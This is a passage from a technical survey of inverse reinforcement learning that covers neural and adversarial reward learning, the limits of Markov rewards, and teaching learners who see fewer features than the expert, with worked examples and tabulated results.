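| Linear, with weights (−0.6, −0.4) | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Gaussian process | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

If roadworks close the slow lane, the learner with the linear reward drives onto the verge, while the one with the Gaussian process correctly takes the fast lane. But the recordings contain no evidence for choosing the fast lane, which follows from the assumption that positions with similar features have similar rewards. The learned reward still lacks the strong penalty for the verge.

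For fixed similarity settings, this reward is also a weighted sum, with the similarities to the reference points as features and the entries of K⁻¹u as weights. The tree's reward is also a weighted sum once its leaves are fixed. These methods add a way to learn the features, but the guarantees from earlier sections don't cover that step because they assume the features are fixed before the recordings arrive.

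### Neural networks as rewards

Deep maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Wulfmeier and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a neural network R_θ for the reward and otherwise keeps the model of the last section. By the chain rule, the gradient of the log-probability of the recordings is

Σ over states of (expert's visits − model's visits) × ∇R_θ(s).

For a linear reward, ∇R_θ(s) is the feature vector φ(s), and the formula reduces to the difference in feature totals.

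In the crossing example, a hidden unit lets training correct an error that a linear reward cannot. When all rewards are zero, the model gives each combination of lights a probability of ¼, while the expert gives ½ to each of the two combinations with one green light. The expert's probabilities minus the model's are +¼ for those two combinations and −¼ for the other two. With a linear reward on the two lights, these differences cancel in the gradient for each weight, so training stays at zero and the resulting controller earns ½ on average. A hidden unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ are 1 for a green light and 0 for a red one, is active only when both lights are green. The gradient for its weight is −¼, so training lowers the reward for two green lights. It then raises the reward for each single green light, and the average return approaches the expert's value of 1.

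This success depends on where the hidden unit starts. If it starts as max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3), it outputs zero for all four combinations, every gradient is zero, and training never leaves the linear solution. A zero gradient in a network may therefore mean only that training is stuck, whereas with a linear reward it means that the learner has found the best weights.

Computing the model's visits requires solving a planning problem at every step, which is impractical for a robot with continuous movements. Guided cost learning, published by Finn, Levine and Abbeel in 2016, instead estimates the normalising sum Z from sampled trajectories, dividing each sample's exponentiated reward by the probability of drawing that sample. The estimate can be far too low if the samples miss routes with high rewards. For example, if one route out of 1,000 has a reward of 10 and the others have 0, Z is about 23,000,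 but a hundred routes drawn uniformly will miss the good one 90% of the time and give an estimate of 1,000. Guided cost learning therefore keeps retraining the policy that produces the samples, so that they concentrate on routes with a high current reward.

The method can learn a cost directly from a robot's state, without hand-designed features. According to Ho and Ermon, it needs relatively little interaction with the environment but works only if linear models, refitted repeatedly for each time step, approximate the dynamics well.

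### From a penalty on costs to an imitation algorithm

Ho and Ermon wanted to know which policy results from inferring a cost and then optimising it, when the cost can be any function of state and action. In their framework the analyst chooses a penalty ψ(c), called a regulariser, for each cost function c. Inverse reinforcement learning then finds the cost that maximises

−ψ(c) + min over π of (E_π[c] − H(π)) − E_expert[c],

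where E_π[c] is the expected discounted cost of policy π and H(π) is the entropy of its actions. This favours costs that are low for the expert and high for every other policy. Ho and Ermon prove that optimising the inferred cost gives the policy that minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π), with ψ*(x) = max over c of (x·c − ψ(c)).

Here ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert. The proof treats the problem as a maximisation over costs and a minimisation over policies. Because the set of possible occupancy measures is convex and the entropy is strictly concave, swapping the order of the two doesn't change the solution. For a fixed policy, maximising over costs gives the ψ* term. The analyst can therefore skip the cost function and minimise a distance between occupancy measures, and the choice of ψ determines which distance.

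- If ψ is constant, every cost function is equally acceptable. Any difference between the occupancy measures can then be magnified without limit, so ψ* is infinite unless they are identical. The learner must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly.
- If ψ is zero for linear costs with weights of length at most 1 and infinite for all others, ψ* is the Euclidean distance between the feature totals. This is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with an entropy term. Restricting the weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1 gives Syed and Schapire's class.
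- The adversarial regulariser accepts any cost function that is negative everywhere, but applies a penalty that depends on the costs of the expert's recorded state-action pairs. For a pair with cost x, the penalty is −x − log(1 − eˣ). It is smallest at x = −0.69 and grows without limit as x approaches zero.

With the adversarial regulariser, ψ* equals the best score of a classifier D that tries to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's:

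max over D of E_π[log D] + E_expert[log(1 − D)].

Up to a constant, this is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are equal. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the motive for this choice, which was to get an algorithm that works in large state and action spaces without restricting the cost to a few basis functions.

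The table applies the three distances to three controllers at the crossing.

| Controller | Average reward | Linear class | Adversarial | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both green or both red | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | infinite |
| Each light set by its own coin toss | ½ | 0 | 0.43 | infinite |
| Expert's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The linear class doesn't distinguish between these controllers. The constant regulariser distinguishes the expert's policy from the other two but doesn't show which of them is closer to it. The adversarial distance ranks them correctly, which gives the learner a direction in which to improve.

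The algorithm alternates between two updates. It samples trajectories from the current policy and adjusts the classifier, a neural network, to separate them from the expert's recordings. It then changes the policy to reduce the cost log D, while limiting how far the policy moves in each update. For the controller that tosses a coin for each light, the best classifier gives D = ⅓ when exactly one light is green and D = 1 otherwise. The costs are −1.10 and 0, so the policy shifts towards turning exactly one light green.

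If the learner matches the expert perfectly, the best classifier outputs ½ everywhere, so the cost is the same for every state and action. Such a cost contains no information about the expert's preferences and is useless as a reward in a new environment.

If J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, each scaled to sum to 1, Pinsker's inequality bounds the gap to the expert by 2√J/(1−γ) for any reward between −1 and 1, linear or not. But a neural network classifier may miss differences between the two, so its score can understate J. Even if it can't separate learner from expert, the gap may still be large. With a fixed list of features, by contrast, one can compute the worst linear reward exactly from the feature totals.

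### Results against the two linear baselines

Ho and Ermon tested the algorithm on nine simulated control tasks. They compared it with two linear baselines, one using Abbeel and Ng's class of reward functions and the other using Syed and Schapire's. Both baselines had the same policy network and amount of practice in the environment as the algorithm. They also tested behavioural cloning, which trained a network to predict the expert's action from the state. Each recording contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average returns for the smallest number of recordings tested on each task.

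| Task (recordings) | Expert | Abbeel and Ng's class | Syed and Schapire's class | Adversarial | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (1) | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 72 |
| Hopper (4) | 3,571 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 51 |
| Walker (4) | 6,717 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 32 |
| HalfCheetah (4) | 4,463 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | −494 |
| Ant (4) | 4,228 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 1,612 |
| Humanoid (80) | 9,575 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 1,397 |

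On the one-legged Hopper, a linear class was enough to match the expert with four recordings. On the four-legged Ant, both linear methods did far worse than random actions, which earn −70. More recordings didn't help. With 25, Abbeel and Ng's class earned −5,122, while the adversarial method earned 4,133. Inadequate features would explain this pattern, but the experiment didn't try better features or rule out a failure of the policy search. Blaming the features would also not answer the critics of linear rewards, who object that good features are hard to choose.

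The adversarial method did not always earn the highest reward. On Reacher, a simulated arm, with four recordings, behavioural cloning earned −11, the adversarial method −67 and the expert −4. On the three simplest tasks, the adversarial method sometimes tied with other methods and had a few small losses, although Ho and Ermon write that it always beat the others there. On the mountain car task with four recordings, for example, it earned −101.4, while the method using Abbeel and Ng's class earned −99.3.

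The method needs fewer expert demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Training on the Ant task used 500 iterations of 50,000 state-action pairs each, or 25 million in total. Ho and Ermon say the expert needed a comparable number to learn the task from the true reward.

### Why a richer class needs more data

The constant regulariser leaves no difference between learner and expert, but Ho and Ermon explain that it fails in practice. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the recordings, so exact matching would forbid the learner from visiting them, even if the expert visits them often.

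Suppose an expert visits 1,000 state-action pairs equally often, and we record 200 independent visits. About 82% of the pairs will be missing from the recordings. A class that contains every reward function with values between −1 and 1 includes one that gives 1 to each recorded pair and −1 to each missing pair. Under this reward, the recordings average 1, but the expert's behaviour averages about −0.64. If a learner used the recorded average as its estimate of the expert's performance, the expert's own policy would appear to fall short of the expert by about 1.64 per step, out of a possible 2.

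A single feature between −1 and 1, chosen before seeing the data, is much less prone to sampling error. Its average over 200 visits typically differs from the true average by at most 0.07. A typical error of 0.1 requires about 100 visits for one fixed feature and about 64,000 for the class of all rewards, and the larger figure grows in proportion to the number of pairs. The class of all rewards requires more data because it can be used to distinguish any two behaviours, including the expert's true behaviour and a finite sample of it.

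The alternative to more data is to restrict the rewards in some other way. Gaussian processes favour smooth rewards, and pruning limits the size of a tree. The adversarial penalty isn't enough by itself, because a classifier of unlimited size could memorise the recorded pairs. Ho and Ermon's classifier had only two hidden layers of 100 units, which is probably much of the reason it generalised. Unlike a list of features, such restrictions are hard to state in terms of the task, so a designer can't easily check whether they exclude the true reward.

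### A test of wrong, frozen and redundant features

Linear rewards remain in use, partly because they make theorems possible. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader who configures the environment in which a follower acts. The leader infers the follower's reward to predict how the follower will respond to a change. The proofs assume a linear reward with known features, so the paper also tests what happens when the features are wrong.

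In the test, the leader sets the insulation and airflow in a building with eight zones, and the follower runs the heating and cooling. The follower's reward is minus a weighted sum of squared temperature deviations and control effort. The method combines estimates from successive configurations and discards directions in weight space about which the follower's behaviour provides little information. The score is the leader's return, where less negative is better.

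| Reward features | Leader's return |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.6 ± 0.9 |
| True reward also contains products of two zones' deviations, which the learner lacks | between −128.4 ± 1.7 and −129.5 ± 2.3 |
| Three largest temperature weights frozen at their true values | −141.4 ± 2.5 |
| Three least informative weights frozen at wrong values | −129.9 ± 1.9 |
| Two redundant features added | −131.8 ± 1.6 |
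| Five redundant features added | −130.9 ± 1.0 |
| Leader ignores the follower's response | −153.2 |

(The paper gives the number of runs for each altered condition as five in one place and three in another.)

Missing and redundant features caused the leader almost no loss. Oddly, the largest loss came from freezing weights at their true values; these weights made up 80% of the total temperature weight. Freezing three other weights at 1 did no visible harm, although their true values were 8, 3 and 8. Kusaka and colleagues attribute this to the method's tendency to discard those directions anyway.

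The leader's return is a poor measure of whether the inferred reward is right. In the test with missing products, a leader that knew the true reward scored between −155.8 and −171.4, worse than the leader that inferred a wrong reward. Kusaka and colleagues explain that the true reward penalises one office's temperature so heavily that the leader's gradients become unstable, whereas the inferred reward is smoother. Freezing the largest weights at their true values probably brings back part of that instability. The test therefore shows that this leader can tolerate some wrong features, but it is little evidence of how well a learner would imitate the follower.

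### Classification, regression and a different assumption

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses no reward features. It assumes a soft-optimal expert with a temperature of 1 and starts from log π(a|s), which is itself a reward that explains the expert's policy π. Under this reward, every state has value log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, so the soft-optimal policy is exactly π. An ordinary classifier that predicts actions from states can estimate π.

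As the last section showed, potential shaping leaves one free number per state. The method fixes these numbers by requiring that

Σ over actions of μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s) in every state,

where the analyst chooses the reference probabilities μ and the value g. In the simplest version, μ puts all its weight on one "anchor" action, such as doing nothing, whose reward the analyst knows.

The driver who chooses a position once per trip is an easy case. The driver chooses the fast lane on 60% of trips, the slow lane on 30% and the verge on 10%, so the log-probabilities are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. If the slow lane has a known reward of 0, the rewards are 0.69 for the fast lane and −1.10 for the verge. The linear fit in the last section gave 1.39 for the fast lane, 0.69 for the slow lane and −0.41 for the verge, with the same differences between positions.

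When actions affect later states, the method also has to separate immediate rewards from future ones. It estimates a function Q by repeated regression, each time fitting

log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ × (average of the previous Q at the next state, with actions drawn from μ).

The recovered reward is r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − (average of Q(s,·) under μ) + g(s). No step requires solving a planning problem or training a reward and a policy against each other.

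The error bound still contains a term for a class that is too small. With n recorded transitions, and leaving aside logarithms and a factor for how well the recordings cover the reference actions, the reward error is of order

(1/(1−γ)) × (ε_F + √(d_F/n) + √(d_U/(p·n))).

Here d_F and d_U measure the complexity of the regression and classification models, p is a lower bound on the probability of any action, and ε_F is the regression model's worst-case error in representing its own targets. Like ε_R for linear rewards, ε_F doesn't shrink with more data, and the bound multiplies it by 1/(1−γ). The last term becomes large if the expert almost never takes some action.

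The experiments compared the method with DeepPQR, an earlier neural method that requires an anchor action. With 200 trajectories and a rarely used anchor, the new method's mean squared error on the reward was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common anchor, the errors were 0.60 for the new method and 0.70 for DeepPQR. As the number of actions grew to 40, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while the new method's stayed below 0.5. In all these tests, the anchor's true reward was zero, as both methods assumed. The experiments did not include a linear baseline.

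The analyst thus replaces an assumption about features with an assumption about one action's reward, or an average reward, in every state. If that assumption is wrong, the recovered reward still explains the behaviour and gives the right differences in value between policies in the same environment, but those differences may be wrong if the transition probabilities change.

### Tasks that no reward can express

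Even a reward with a separate feature for every state-action pair cannot express some tasks. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define a task as a set of acceptable policies, each of which fixes one action per state. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies are optimal and all others do strictly worse. They prove that some environments have tasks that no reward can express, whether the reward depends on only the current state and action or also on the next state. One of their examples is a grid in which an agent should always move in the same direction, but any direction is acceptable.

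A variant of the crossing shows why. The controller alternates between setting the first road's light and the second road's. The state records which light is to be set next but not how the other light is set. The task is to give exactly one road a green light, so the acceptable policies are (green, red) and (red, green).

The controller's choices don't affect which state comes next. The value of a policy is therefore the discounted reward from its choice for the first road plus the discounted reward from its choice for the second. Adding up these parts gives

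V(green, red) + V(red, green) = V(green, green) + V(red, red),

because each side contains both choices for both roads. If the two acceptable policies are optimal, the left side is twice the highest possible value. Neither policy on the right can exceed that value, so both must equal it. Any reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal also makes two green lights optimal. Letting the acceptable policies differ in value doesn't help, since they can't both beat both of the others.

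Matching the occupancy measure fails here too. Suppose the expert tosses a coin for the first light and always sets the second to the opposite colour, so each light is green half the time. The only policy that has this occupancy measure and chooses using just the current state tosses a separate coin for each light, so half the time both lights are green or neither is.

Such tasks came up in nearly every setting that Abel and colleagues tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that no reward could express some of the sets. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A linear program can easily check whether a reward exists for a given task and environment by comparing the acceptable policies with those that differ from them in one action. *On the Limitations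 of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which a reward can express multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks.

The controller's problem disappears if the state also records the first light's colour. A reward of 1 for setting the second light to the opposite colour then expresses the task, and a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure always gives exactly one road a green light.

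## When the learner sees fewer features than the expert (2018)

At the original crossing, a learner without the feature for two green lights could match the expert's totals and still earn no reward. The expert may know about that feature. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) work out how much reward the learner can lose from such a mismatch and what the expert can do about it. Their expert is a teacher who chooses what to demonstrate and can also give the learner new features.

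The true reward is R(s) = w*·φ(s), with w* scaled to length 1. The teacher sees the k features φ(s), and the learner sees Aφ(s), where A is a matrix with k columns and one row per learner feature. In the simplest case, A deletes some features and keeps the rest. It can also combine features, as when a sensor reports only the sum of two quantities. The learner still knows which state it is in and can plan over all states. It runs a feature-matching algorithm on the features it sees, which gives a policy π_L for which Aμ(π_L) is close to Aμ(π_T), where π_T is the teacher's policy.

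### Teaching risk

Some changes in the true totals leave the learner's totals exactly as they were. These changes form the kernel of A. The teaching risk is the most reward that a change of length 1 in the kernel can carry:

ρ(A; w*) = max of w*·v over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The best v points along the projection of w* onto the kernel, so ρ is the length of that projection and lies between 0 and 1. If A only deletes features, ρ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the deleted features.

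At the crossing, the true reward has weights 1, 1 and −2 on "first road green", "second road green" and "both green". Scaled to length 1, the weights are 0.41, 0.41 and −0.82. A learner that sees only the first two features has a teaching risk of 0.82.

The size of the risk depends on the units of the features. If the third feature were 10 instead of 1 when both lights are green, its weight would be −0.2 before scaling and the risk would drop to 0.14, although the task and what the learner can see would be unchanged. The possible differences in totals would grow to compensate, so only the product of risk and difference is informative about lost reward.

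### The bound and its proof

Suppose the learner matches the teacher to within ε in its own features, ‖A(μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))‖ < ε. Haug and colleagues prove that the true returns then satisfy

|V(π_T) − V(π_L)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam μ(Π).

Here μ(Π) is the set of feature totals that policies can reach, and its diameter is the largest distance between two of them. σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector perpendicular to A's kernel.

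The proof splits the difference in totals, d = μ(π_T) − μ(π_L), into a part inside the kernel and a part perpendicular to it. The learner sees only the perpendicular part. A multiplies the length of that part by at least σ(A), and the result is shorter than ε, so the part itself is shorter than ε/σ(A). Since the weight vector has length 1, the perpendicular part changes the return by less than this same amount. The part inside the kernel can be as long as the diameter, and each unit of it changes the return by at most ρ. Adding the two bounds gives the theorem.

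More demonstrations and a better algorithm shrink ε but don't affect the second term. At the crossing, the expert and the worst learner that matches it on the seen features have totals that differ by ½ on the unseen feature. The gap between their returns is exactly ½ × 0.82 = 0.41 (1 in the original units, before scaling the weights).

The first term matters when a feature has only a small effect on what the learner observes. For example, a learner whose two features are x and x + 0.01y can recover y from them, so y no longer contributes to the teaching risk. But σ(A) is about 0.007, so an error of 0.05 in the learner's totals allows an error of about 7 in the true ones.

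### Five cells and a cautious teacher

The paper's example is a row of five cells, each with its own indicator feature. The rewards, before scaling, are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. Scaling the weights to length 1 divides these rewards by 1.58. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. The returns below use γ = 0.9.

The best policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, earning 3.92. Suppose the learner sees only the feature of the centre cell. That cell's weight is zero, so w* lies entirely in the kernel and the teaching risk is 1. The worst policy is the mirror image of the best. It goes left and then alternates between the first two cells, earning −3.92. Both policies pass through the centre equally often, so the learner can't distinguish them.

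A suboptimal teacher can be safer. If the teacher goes to the centre and then alternates between the centre and the cell to its right, it earns 1.32. This policy visits the centre as often as the movement rules allow, so a learner that matches it must also go to the centre and return every second step. The learner can choose only which side to step out on. In the worst case it always steps left and earns −1.32, which is much better than the worst case with the optimal teacher.

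However, a learner that chooses with equal probability between the demonstrated policy and its mirror image earns zero on average with either teacher. The cautious teacher narrows the range of outcomes but also removes any chance of earning 3.92.

Adding features changes which teacher is safer. The table shows the theorem's bound for exact matching and the largest gap that can occur, both with the optimal teacher.

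| Cells the learner sees | Teaching risk | Bound on the gap | Largest actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1 | 8.30 | 7.85 |
| Centre and right end | 0.77 | 6.43 | 0 |
| Centre and both ends | 0.45 | 3.71 | 0 |

Once the learner sees the right end, the optimal teacher is perfectly safe, because no other policy visits that cell as often. The cautious teacher still leaves the learner with a possible return of −1.32, since stepping left or right from the centre makes no difference at the right end. The bound barely reflects the improvement. (The floor from Syed and Schapire's analysis, 2ε_R/(1−γ), is looser still, at 12.6 for the first two rows and 6.3 for the third.)

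### Whether the best policy looks best to the learner

The teaching risk is also meant to show whether a learner can make sense of an optimal demonstration. Haug and colleagues state that if the risk is above zero, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. (The all-zero reward is the usual exception.)

The proof assumes that the reachable totals form a solid region with a smooth boundary, like a ball. Each boundary point then has a single outward direction and is optimal only for rewards in that direction. If the learner cannot express w*, it cannot express any positive multiple of w* either, so the policy that is optimal under w* looks suboptimal to the learner.

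But the model has finitely many states and actions, so the reachable totals form a polytope, like the car's triangle. Each corner is the best point for a range of directions. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) write this range as an intersection of half-spaces, with one inequality for each state and each alternative action. The true weights are in this range, and a reward the learner can express may be in it too.

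The second row of the table is such a case. A reward of 1 for the right end and 0 elsewhere makes going right the only optimal policy. The learner can express this reward, but the teaching risk is 0.77, so the proposition fails.

That case suggests a more useful test, which is whether the teacher's policy is the only optimal one for some reward the learner can express. If it is, a learner that matches the teacher's totals exactly must copy the teacher, because equal totals give both policies the same value under that reward. This holds however large the teaching risk is. If the centre cell is the learner's only feature, the optimal teacher fails this test, because a positive reward for the centre would make the learner stay near it and a negative one would stop it from crossing the centre to get to the right.

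The assumption of a solid region also fails whenever the features are indicators of regions that divide up the whole state space. The totals then always add up to 1/(1−γ), so they lie in a flat slice with no interior. For the same reason, the teaching risk can be high even when every policy earns the same reward. If all five cells had the same reward, for example, a learner that saw only the centre would still have a risk of 0.89.

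A second theorem doesn't depend on the shape of the region. It says that there is a reward with weights of length 1 on the learner's features under which the truly optimal policy falls short of the best by at most

diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ/√(1 − ρ²),

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. To find this reward, split w* into a part the learner can express and a part in the kernel. Under the whole of w*, no policy beats the optimal one. Removing the unseen part can change the comparison by at most ρ times the diameter. What remains has length √(1 − ρ²), and rescaling it for the learner's features produces the other factors. The bound goes to zero with the risk and becomes infinite as the risk approaches 1. For the centre and right end it is about 10, while a reward of 1 for the right end can't earn more than 4.3 in total, so here it says nothing.

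### Choosing which features to teach

If demonstrations can't remove the gap, the teacher can add features. For a car, this could mean installing a sensor, and for a human student, pointing out something to watch. Each new feature f adds a row to A. Teaching f = w* would reduce the risk to zero, but that amounts to telling the learner the reward. The teacher can therefore choose only from a fixed list of teachable features, which might reflect the available sensors or the concepts a student can grasp.

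In Haug and colleagues' pseudocode for the algorithm, TRGreedy, the teacher starts each round by checking whether the learner's true return is within a threshold of the teacher's own. If it isn't, the teacher adds the feature that lowers the teaching risk most, and the learner trains a new policy on the enlarged set of features. The process stops when the gap is small enough or the teacher has added the maximum number of features allowed.

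A short calculation shows what the greedy step selects. Let p be the part of w* in the kernel, and q the part of the new feature in the kernel. After the learner has received the feature, the squared risk is

ρ² − (p·q)²/‖q‖².

The best feature to add is therefore the one whose unseen part aligns most closely with the unseen part of the reward. In the five-cell world, starting from the centre, adding the feature for either end cell lowers the risk from 1 to 0.77, while adding the feature for either of the other two cells lowers it only to 0.95.

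Choosing features greedily can miss good combinations. Suppose a learner starts with no features, w* is (1, 0, 0), and the teachable features are (1, 10, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The first two together reveal the reward exactly. But the third lowers the risk most on its own, so the greedy teacher starts with it, and after two features the risk is still 0.7. The greedy rule also ignores σ(A), so it may select a feature that the learner can barely detect.

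A NIPS reviewer of *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) asked how anyone could compute the risk in practice, since inverse reinforcement learning is for cases where w* is unknown. The reviewer later wrote that the authors' response had helped clarify this. In the model, the teacher knows both w* and A, so Abbeel and Ng's driver, who can list the considerations but not their weights, could not run TRGreedy. The driver might still manage a rough version when A only deletes features, because the risk then depends only on the missing features' share of the total squared weight.

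### What the experiments found

The experiments used grids divided into regions like Abbeel and Ng's. In the first experiment, a 20 by 20 grid had 100 regions. For every number of learner features from 1 to 100, Haug and colleagues drew five random matrices A and a random reward for each. The learner ran the projection algorithm on demonstrations from an optimal teacher. Haug and colleagues scored the learner's policy from 0 (the worst possible return) to 1 (the best), and repeated the test for three discount factors.

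The learner's performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, as the theorem would suggest. But performance was often high and varied little even at fairly large risks, and Haug and colleagues call their bound "overly conservative in general". Adding random features lowers the risk slowly. If the matrices favour no direction, the average squared risk with ℓ features is 1 − ℓ/100, so a learner with 75 features still has a risk of about 0.5.

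One reason for the pessimism, as the five-cell world shows, is that the theorem covers every learner that matches the totals, including one that ends up with the worst policy. But when the projection algorithm sees just the centre, its planner returns only policies that seek the centre or avoid it. If the algorithm starts from such a policy, it matches the optimal teacher with a mix that avoids the centre 92% of the time and seeks it 8% of the time. Depending on how the planner breaks ties, this mix earns between −0.88 and 0.88, far from both the theoretical worst case of −3.92 and the teacher's 3.92.

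Learners with a high risk did better when the discount factor was larger. Haug and colleagues explain that with heavy discounting an agent has to reach a good region quickly, so it must recognise the ones nearby, whereas with light discounting it only needs to know of one good region, even a distant one. The theorem doesn't capture this, because its bound on the absolute gap grows with the diameter, which grows with the discount factor.

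The second experiment used 25 regions. A few had high rewards, a few were obstacles with large penalties, and the rest had rewards close to zero. The learner began with five random features. In most of the 100 runs, TRGreedy first taught the indicator of a high-reward region or an obstacle. This is close to what the formula gives, since those regions have the largest weights and squaring the weights removes the sign that separates rewards from penalties.

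The third experiment compared three ways of choosing from 70 random teachable features, again over 100 runs on the larger grid. TRGreedy did much better than random choice. A teacher who simulated the learner with each remaining feature and picked the one with the best result did slightly better than TRGreedy, but took far longer. That teacher also has to know which algorithm the learner uses, because simulating a different matching algorithm from the learner's can give badly wrong results, as the mirrored policies show. TRGreedy needs only w* and the kernel of A. The evidence all comes from small grids with indicator features, which don't differ in scale.

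### Learners with limits of their own

A learner may see every feature and still be unable or unwilling to do what the teacher does. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, give the example of a robot that demonstrates a roast chicken recipe to a vegetarian. In their model, the learner matches the teacher's feature totals as closely as its own constraints allow.

A learner may match the teacher's discounted feature totals as closely as it can and still earn very little. Suppose an agent collects stars worth 1 and pluses worth 0.9, and the discounted totals of the two can sum to at most 10. An optimal teacher collects only stars, so its star and plus totals are (10, 0). The learner avoids the area around the stars, which limits its star total to 1. The closest it can get to the teacher is (1, 0), with a return of 1, because collecting pluses would move it further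 from a teacher who collected none. A teacher who knew about this constraint would demonstrate (1, 9) instead, which the learner can match exactly for a return of 9.1.

Tschiatschek and colleagues tested this on 10-by-10 grids containing stars, pluses and dots, with each dot worth a reward of 0.2. Green distractors lay near the stars and yellow ones near the pluses, and each of the five learners avoided more distractors than the one before. The constraints against distractors were soft, so a learner could break them but took a penalty. The table gives each learner's average reward over 10 random grids.

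| What the learner avoids | Teacher ignores the constraints | Teacher allows for them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Green distractors within 1 cell | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Green within 2 cells, yellow in the same cell | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Green within 2 cells, yellow within 1 | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Green and yellow within 2 cells | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The optimal demonstration was nearly useless to every constrained learner. As in the five-cell world, the best demonstration to give a learner depends on what that learner can do with it.

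When the teacher doesn't know the learner's constraints, it can discover them by watching how the learner responds. Tschiatschek and colleagues give two methods, both for hard constraints. In the first, the teacher keeps an outer estimate of the feature totals that the learner can reach and demonstrates the best policy within it. If the learner falls short, the teacher uses its response to rule out part of the estimate and tries again. Once the learner comes within ε of the demonstration, its return is within ε of the best that its constraints allow. With m linear constraints and k features, this can take on the order of m^k rounds.

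In the second method, the teacher demonstrates something slightly better than what the learner just did, with totals a short step from the learner's in the direction of w*. In the example above, a learner at (1, 0) might see a demonstration with totals (3, 1.8). The nearest totals it can reach are (1, 1.8), so it starts to collect pluses. The learner's return rises in every round as long as the teacher can find a policy with the required totals. In the experiments, both methods did almost as well as a teacher who knew the constraints from the start. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019), the reviewers found the empirical results weak, citing poor scalability and the restriction to linear rewards, but thought the new problem outweighed these weaknesses.

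Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, restrict the teacher in a similar way, but with neural networks and no linear reward. Their student can't see everything the teacher sees. In one maze, the teacher sees all the neighbouring cells, while the student sees only three cells ahead and has to turn to look around. Two situations that call for different actions can then look identical to the student, and no amount of imitation will let it match the teacher. This is a stricter limit than in the five-cell world, where the learner could carry out the best policy if it knew what that policy was.

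Mammadov and colleagues train two networks that map the teacher's and the student's observations to a shared representation, and the teacher learns to act from that representation alone. They keep the teacher's reward signal from changing these two networks, because it would push information that only the teacher has into the shared representation. They report a smaller imitation gap than strong baselines, and their method doesn't change the reward or retrain the student afterwards.

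### Teachers who know less, and nonlinear rewards

In Haug and colleagues' work, the teacher knows exactly what the learner sees. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) drops that assumption for a learner that ignores one of d features. The simulated teacher considers d + 1 possible learners, one with all the features and d that each lack a different one. Other papers limit what the teacher knows about the learner's progress. In *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (2021), the teacher chooses the order of demonstrations without knowing how the learner updates its reward. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023), the teacher has to infer the learner's current reward from its behaviour in a few chosen states.

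Haug and colleagues left nonlinear settings to future work, and their definition of teaching risk doesn't carry over directly because it relies on a fixed weight vector and a matrix. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019), which studies teachers that adapt their demonstrations to the learner's mistakes. In a driving simulator, the teacher gets a reward of 1 for driving in the carpool lane, but a penalty of 5 for driving there when police are present. The learner has one feature for the carpool lane and another for the police.

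A learner with a linear reward made no progress on roads with both a carpool lane and police, whichever demonstrations it received. The adaptive teacher did worse overall than one that chose demonstrations at random, because it kept returning to these roads, which the learner could not learn. A second learner added the square of another weighted sum of the same features to its reward. If c and d are the weights of the carpool lane and the police in that sum, the square contains the term 2cd when both are present, which can supply the penalty. This learner made progress, and the adaptive teacher taught it much faster than the random teacher did.

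Kamalaruban and colleagues conclude that the learner's features and form of reward have to be powerful enough for the behaviour it has to learn. Their main theorem assumes this, requiring that some setting of the learner's parameters brings its return to within ε/2 of the teacher's. Under that assumption, the theorem shows that the number of demonstrations grows only with log(1/ε). A single extra feature, equal to 1 when the car is in the carpool lane and police are present, would also have made the reward linear. The teacher would then have to notice that the lesson was failing because of a missing feature, and work out which one.

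## Bounding the learner's loss and finding missing features (2018 onward)

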